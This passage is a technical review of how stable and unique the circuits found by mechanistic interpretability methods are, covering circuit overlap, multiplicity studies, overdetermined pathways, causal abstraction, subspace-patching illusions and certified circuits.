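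For example, suppose the output is $\min(m, 1)$, and the connection's value $m$ is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true score is −1. EAP gives a score of 0 and misses the connection, because the gradient at $m=3$ is 0. Averaging the gradient between the two values fixes this. The gradient is 0 from 3 to 1 and 1 from 1 to 0, so its average is 1/3, and multiplying by the change of −3 gives −1.

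For the last step, the variance analysis uses the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full network give different answers. A circuit with a low error is faithful in this limited sense.

### Measuring the overlap between circuits

Researchers usually compare two circuits by their Jaccard overlap, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

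$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}.$$

If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 60, they contain 140 different connections in total, so their overlap is $60/140 \approx 0.43$. Two random choices of 100 connections from 1,000 share about 10, for an overlap of $10/190 \approx 0.05$. In GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections, two random circuits of 200 connections have an overlap of about 0.003.

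The measure also depends on the circuits' relative sizes. A circuit with 10 connections that lies entirely inside one with 100 has an overlap of 0.10, even though the two are consistent.

### Changing the prompts, the contrast and the settings

Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits vary in GPT-2 small and two versions of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They used three standard tasks, which were indirect object identification, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and Greater-Than, in which the network completes a span of years with a later year.

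They first scored single connections in GPT-2 small using exact patching. A connection's score typically varied across prompts with a standard deviation of about half its average. With EAP, a fast approximation of patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the average, so the approximation adds considerable noise.

They then tested whole circuits. In one test they resampled the prompts 100 times with replacement, so that some prompts appeared twice and others not at all, and repeated the discovery each time. In two others they generated new prompts or paraphrased the old ones. The averages over models and tasks were as follows:

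| What changed | Overlap between circuits | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections when their overlap is 0.561, and about 88% when it is 0.79. Circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that individual connections fluctuate with sampling noise, while the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes in the prompts. The table does not clearly support this. An average over new prompts should vary about as much as one over an equal number of resampled prompts, so sampling noise alone doesn't explain why resampling did so much worse. The rows also cover different tasks, because the researchers didn't paraphrase the prompts for verb agreement.

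The circuit found also depends on the contrasting inputs. In a separate experiment on GPT-2 small, the researchers created these inputs by adding random noise to the word embeddings, at strengths from 0.01 to 5. The set of important connections changed with the strength of the noise, and the overlap was most erratic around 0.2. These results need not contradict each other, since the connections that transmit a slight disturbance may differ from those that transmit a large one. But a paper that reports "the circuit" for a behaviour should state which contrast it used.

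Finally, they kept the data fixed and changed the method's settings, such as whether to combine scores by sum or median. For the instruction-tuned Llama model on Greater-Than, six of seven settings gave circuits with an error of 0.19 or 0.20. One of these circuits had 28 connections and another had 10, and the two shared only three, for an overlap of $3/35 \approx 0.086$. The overlap is low partly because the circuits differ in size, but it would have been 0.36 if the larger circuit had contained all ten of the smaller one's connections.

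The results for indirect object identification are less informative. The lowest overlap on this task was 0.071, between circuits of six and nine connections that shared only one. But each of the seven circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of the prompts. Such circuits hardly explain the behaviour, so the low overlap between them doesn't show that good circuits would also differ.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap over at least 100 resamplings, and they tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They acknowledge that their measure counts every connection equally. A circuit with a stable core of strong connections and an unstable fringe of weak ones would still have low overlap.

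### Thousands of defensible analyses

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested a grid of choices for circuit discovery, all taken from published software, whereas the 70 teams in the brain imaging study chose their own methods. The grid combined scoring methods, ways of switching off components, contrasting prompts, measures of success, size thresholds, prompt wordings and random samples of prompts. Mahale fixed the plan in advance and applied it to GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit.

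The EU's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk systems work, and such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst would write something incompatible. Mahale therefore turned each circuit into a simple claim about whether most of it lies in the early, middle or late layers and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. The main measure is the flip rate, the probability that two randomly chosen analyses lead to different claims. For example, if six of ten analyses lead to "early" and four to "late", then 24 of the 45 pairs disagree, and the flip rate is 0.53.

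Across all analyses, the flip rate was 0.73. The two most common claims were that the behaviour is distributed over the early layers (41% of analyses) and that it is sparse and in the late layers (28%). Fixing the measure of success, the most influential choice in the grid, lowered the flip rate only to 0.59.

When Mahale compares only circuits of equal size, discovered circuits have a flip rate of 0.2746 and random ones 0.4230. Mahale concludes that the discovered circuits carry information, even though analysts would often disagree. Across all sizes, the discovered circuits look worse than random circuits of the same sizes, which had a flip rate of 0.68. Mahale shows that this is an artefact, because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component of the network and so always leads to the same claim.

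These two figures describe disagreement between claims, not between sets of connections, and they average over very different cases:

| Connections in the circuit | Number of circuits | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 242 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Discovered circuits are more consistent than random ones only up to 200 connections. The smallest and largest sizes supply 89% of the pairs behind the averages, and the largest circuits, discovered or random, all lead to the same claim. Leaving out the sizes of 5,000 and 10,000 connections raises the flip rate from 0.2746 to about 0.45 for discovered circuits, and to about 0.70 for random ones. Discovered circuits are still more consistent than random ones, but they disagree with each other much more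 often than the average over all sizes indicates.

The random baseline is also weak. It samples connections uniformly from the whole network, so a discovery method that favoured late layers in any network, trained or not, would beat it. Running the same analyses on GPT-2 with random weights would show whether the consistency comes from what the network learned.

The median overlap between the circuits' connections was only 4%. Differences in circuit size explain part of this, because a circuit of 10 connections can overlap by at most 0.1% with one of 10,000, and such pairs make up about 18% of the total.

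Mahale attributes to Bayat Makou and others the finding that circuits with different connections can implement the same computation. If that were happening here, two circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.015. For comparison, two circuits that are each right on 90% of prompts, with unrelated mistakes, would agree on 82%. The low kappa is better evidence against a shared computation for large circuits than for small ones. Accuracy rose from 51% for the smallest circuits to 95% for the largest, and a circuit that is right about half the time when choosing between two names does little that another circuit could share.

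The study has a single author and covers one small model and one task. Of the planned analyses that ran, more than half gave no circuit. That share was 0.3% under one measure of success and 78% under another, so the results over-represent the first measure. Mahale has planned but not yet run a replication on another model, Pythia-160M.

### When either of two pathways is enough

Some disagreement between circuits would remain even with unlimited data and a single agreed method, because a behaviour can be overdetermined, meaning that several pathways could each produce it alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives an input $X$ that is 0 or 1, copies it to two internal units, $A = X$ and $B = X$, and outputs $Y = A \text{ or } B$, which is 1 if at least one of the units is 1. The output therefore always equals the input.

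Suppose a researcher tests each possible circuit by setting the units outside it to 0:

| Circuit | Output with everything else at 0 | Faithful? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | Always 0 | No | – |
| $A$ only | $X$ | Yes | Yes |
| $B$ only | $X$ | Yes | Yes |
| $A$ and $B$ | $X$ | Yes | No |

Three circuits are perfectly faithful, and two of them are as small as possible. A preference for simpler explanations gives no reason to choose between $A$ and $B$, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

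The opposite test, switching off one unit at a time in the full network, is also misleading. Switching off only $A$ doesn't change the output, because $B$ takes over. Switching off only $B$ doesn't change it either, so neither unit appears to matter.

Setting a unit to 1 separates the candidate circuits. If the input is 0 and the researcher forces $A$ to 1, the real network outputs 1. If the circuit contained only $B$, changing $A$ would have no effect and the output would be 0. Forcing $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit with only $A$ in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both units.

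Adding interventions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. In a real network, it is hard to know which interventions to add, since there may be many backup pathways, and some may operate only on certain inputs. If the available tests can't distinguish two circuits, the researcher should report both, for example by writing that either pathway is sufficient.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

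Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this kind of ambiguity in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They tried two strategies. In the first, they ran every possible circuit as a separate network, kept those that computed the rule perfectly, and then looked for ways to read each unit as a logical operation. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or more than 45,000 explanations in total.

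In the second strategy, the researchers started from an algorithm and looked for its intermediate steps inside the network. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. The researchers tested each possible match between an algorithm and the network with interchange interventions, which copy internal values from a run on one input into a run on another. If the algorithm describes the network, the output should change exactly as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy. With just these two algorithms, they found 159 perfectly accurate matches, including some for each algorithm.

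Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to about 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to about 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation with the first strategy. Training a network on several logical rules at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but the effect levelled off after four rules.

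These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if the only difference is an extra connection that does nothing. XOR also has only four possible inputs (apart from added noise), so there are few chances to catch a wrong explanation. The researchers repeated the circuit search on a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, though those layers are also tiny. Nobody knows whether a large language model has a comparable number of incompatible explanations, because its circuits can't be enumerated.

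### Matching an algorithm to a random network

The second strategy belongs to causal abstraction, a framework in which a simple algorithm explains a network if interventions on the two have matching effects. Since a network may spread one of the algorithm's variables over many units, researchers use an alignment map to transform the network's activations into new coordinates. They then swap some of these coordinates between two inputs, transform the result back and run the rest of the network. They train the map so that the network's answers match the algorithm's predictions.

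Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this framework can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task, if the map can be arbitrarily complex and some fairly mild assumptions hold. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, that for any possible output, each layer has an activation that produces it, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables.

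Roughly, this works because the activations still identify the input. A complex enough map can use them to look up the algorithm's output, then set activations that make the rest of the network produce that output. The map is then doing the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such a map can be learned from limited data, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. They used indirect object identification and an algorithm with one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". With a non-linear map, Pythia language models with random weights reached perfect interchange accuracy on prompts not used to train the map. The method also matched the algorithm, though less well, to trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task.

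A linear map, by contrast, came close to perfect accuracy on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model only once the model was fully trained, and the map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance. A random network is therefore a useful null model for this method if the map is linear, but almost useless if the map is powerful enough to reach high accuracy on the random network too. The same trade-off appeared with probes, since those with a large hidden layer could memorise random labels.

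A map restricted to linear functions will miss any variable that the network stores in a non-linear way, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complex the map should be. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers can at least report the gap between trained and random networks for every map.

### Interventions that use a dormant pathway

Even with a linear method, a successful intervention can mislead researchers about how the network normally works. Subspace patching changes only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching can activate a normally dormant pathway, which then changes the output as though some feature had changed. The change in output is therefore not enough to conclude that the direction represents the feature.

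Suppose a feature $x$ is either −1 or 1, and a layer contains two units. The first unit, $h_1$, equals $x$, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second, $h_2$, is always 0 in normal use, although later layers would respond to it. The feature reaches the output by a separate route, so that

$$y = x + 2h_2.$$

When $x=-1$, the units are $(-1, 0)$ and the output is −1. When $x=1$, they are $(1,0)$ and the output is 1. If we run the network with $x=-1$ and patch in the value from the $x=1$ run along the direction $(1,1)$, both units increase by 1, giving $(0,1)$. The output becomes $-1 + 2 = 1$, as if $x$ had changed to 1.

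But the network never uses this direction to transmit $x$. The unit that carries the feature has no effect on the output, which depends on a different unit that never carries it. Patching each unit separately would reveal this, because neither patch would change the output.

Makelov and colleagues ask what further evidence would show that a patched direction is faithful, but they don't conclude that subspace patching is unfit for interpretability. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how the original study trained and evaluated its method.

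*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* replies in part that the explanations still let one predict and manipulate the network. That is also true in the small example, where patching along $(1,1)$ reliably flips the output. This may satisfy an engineer who only wants to control the network. But it is the wrong explanation for someone who wants to know how the network produced its answer before anyone intervened, and a monitor checking $h_2$ for the feature would never detect it.

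Interventions are also the main check on attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025 to show how learned features influence one another on a single prompt. An attribution graph describes a more interpretable replacement for the model, so the researchers had to test whether it also held for the original. In one example, Anthropic's model Claude completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin", and the graph has an intermediate step for "Texas". When the researchers replaced the Texas features in the original model with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

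This is good evidence that the model can use such a step. By itself, it doesn't rule out a second route from "Dallas" to "Austin", or entirely rule out a dormant pathway. Removing the Texas features without replacing them is a useful further test because it is less likely to activate a dormant pathway. If "Austin" became much less likely, that would mean the model had depended on those features in the unmodified run.

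### Tests and certificates for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual requirements for a circuit into statistical tests. The tests assess how well the circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. Across six published circuits, the synthetic ones, which researchers had built into a model by hand, met these criteria well, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

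The synthetic circuits are valuable because they show that the tests can detect a real circuit. But such tests evaluate one proposed circuit at a time. In the two-pathway network, the circuit with only $A$ and the competing circuit both preserve the behaviour and contain nothing unnecessary.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that aims to guarantee stability and works with any discovery algorithm. The method makes many random subsets of the data by deleting each example with a fixed probability $p$, runs the algorithm on every subset, and counts how often the algorithm selects each component. A component enters the certified circuit if the share of runs that select it is above a threshold $\tau$, such as 95%. If the algorithm neither selects nor rejects a component that consistently, the method marks it as undecided and leaves it out.

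The guarantee follows from the deletions. Suppose $p = 0.6$ and someone replaces one photograph in the dataset. That photograph is absent from 60% of the subsets, where the algorithm's choices can't change, so the replacement affects at most 40% of the votes. A component that had more than 95% keeps more than 55%, which is still a majority. With $r$ changes, a fraction $p^r$ of the subsets is unaffected, and the largest number of changes that preserves the majority is

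$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

This gives 1 for $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, and 59 for $p=0.99$. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because each dataset in the language experiments had 100 prompts, so a run with 99% of them deleted uses one prompt on average.

Anani and colleagues state the guarantee more strongly, saying that the certified circuit stays exactly the same. The formula doesn't seem to support this. If the algorithm always selects a component unless one particular photograph is present, adding that photograph could lower the component's share from 100% to 60%. The component would keep its majority but fall below the 95% threshold, so the method would now leave it out.

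To test stability across seeds, they repeated the procedure 40 times on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Any two circuits for the same class had an overlap above 0.95 even for the ten least stable classes, and the average was 0.973. This is much higher than the 0.561 for resampled prompts, but the seeds changed only which random deletions the method drew, while the trained network and the photographs stayed the same. Each run averages 1,000 votes, so a component with a true vote share of 95% typically varies by less than one percentage point between runs. Only components very close to the threshold can move in or out of the circuit, and Anani and colleagues describe the procedure as stable by construction.

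The certified circuits were also smaller. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, they needed 12.9% of the connections to answer every test prompt correctly, compared with 30% for ordinary EAP-IG circuits.

For images, Anani and colleagues report that the certified circuits were also more accurate, but higher accuracy isn't the same as faithfulness. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time. With those scores, the network and the circuits can give the same answer on at most 13% of the photographs, so the circuits can't be reproducing what the network does. The test also gives each circuit only photographs of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%.

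Voting over subsets removes much of the variation that comes from the choice of examples, which helps when a circuit would otherwise depend on a few odd photographs. It can't show that the resulting circuit is the only faithful one. Suppose a discovery algorithm examines the units of the two-pathway network in alphabetical order and stops when it finds a faithful circuit. It selects $A$ on every subset that contains both possible inputs, and with enough examples nearly all subsets do. $A$ therefore gets almost all the votes, and the certificate is valid. If the researcher swaps the names of the units, the same procedure certifies the other unit, also with almost all the votes.
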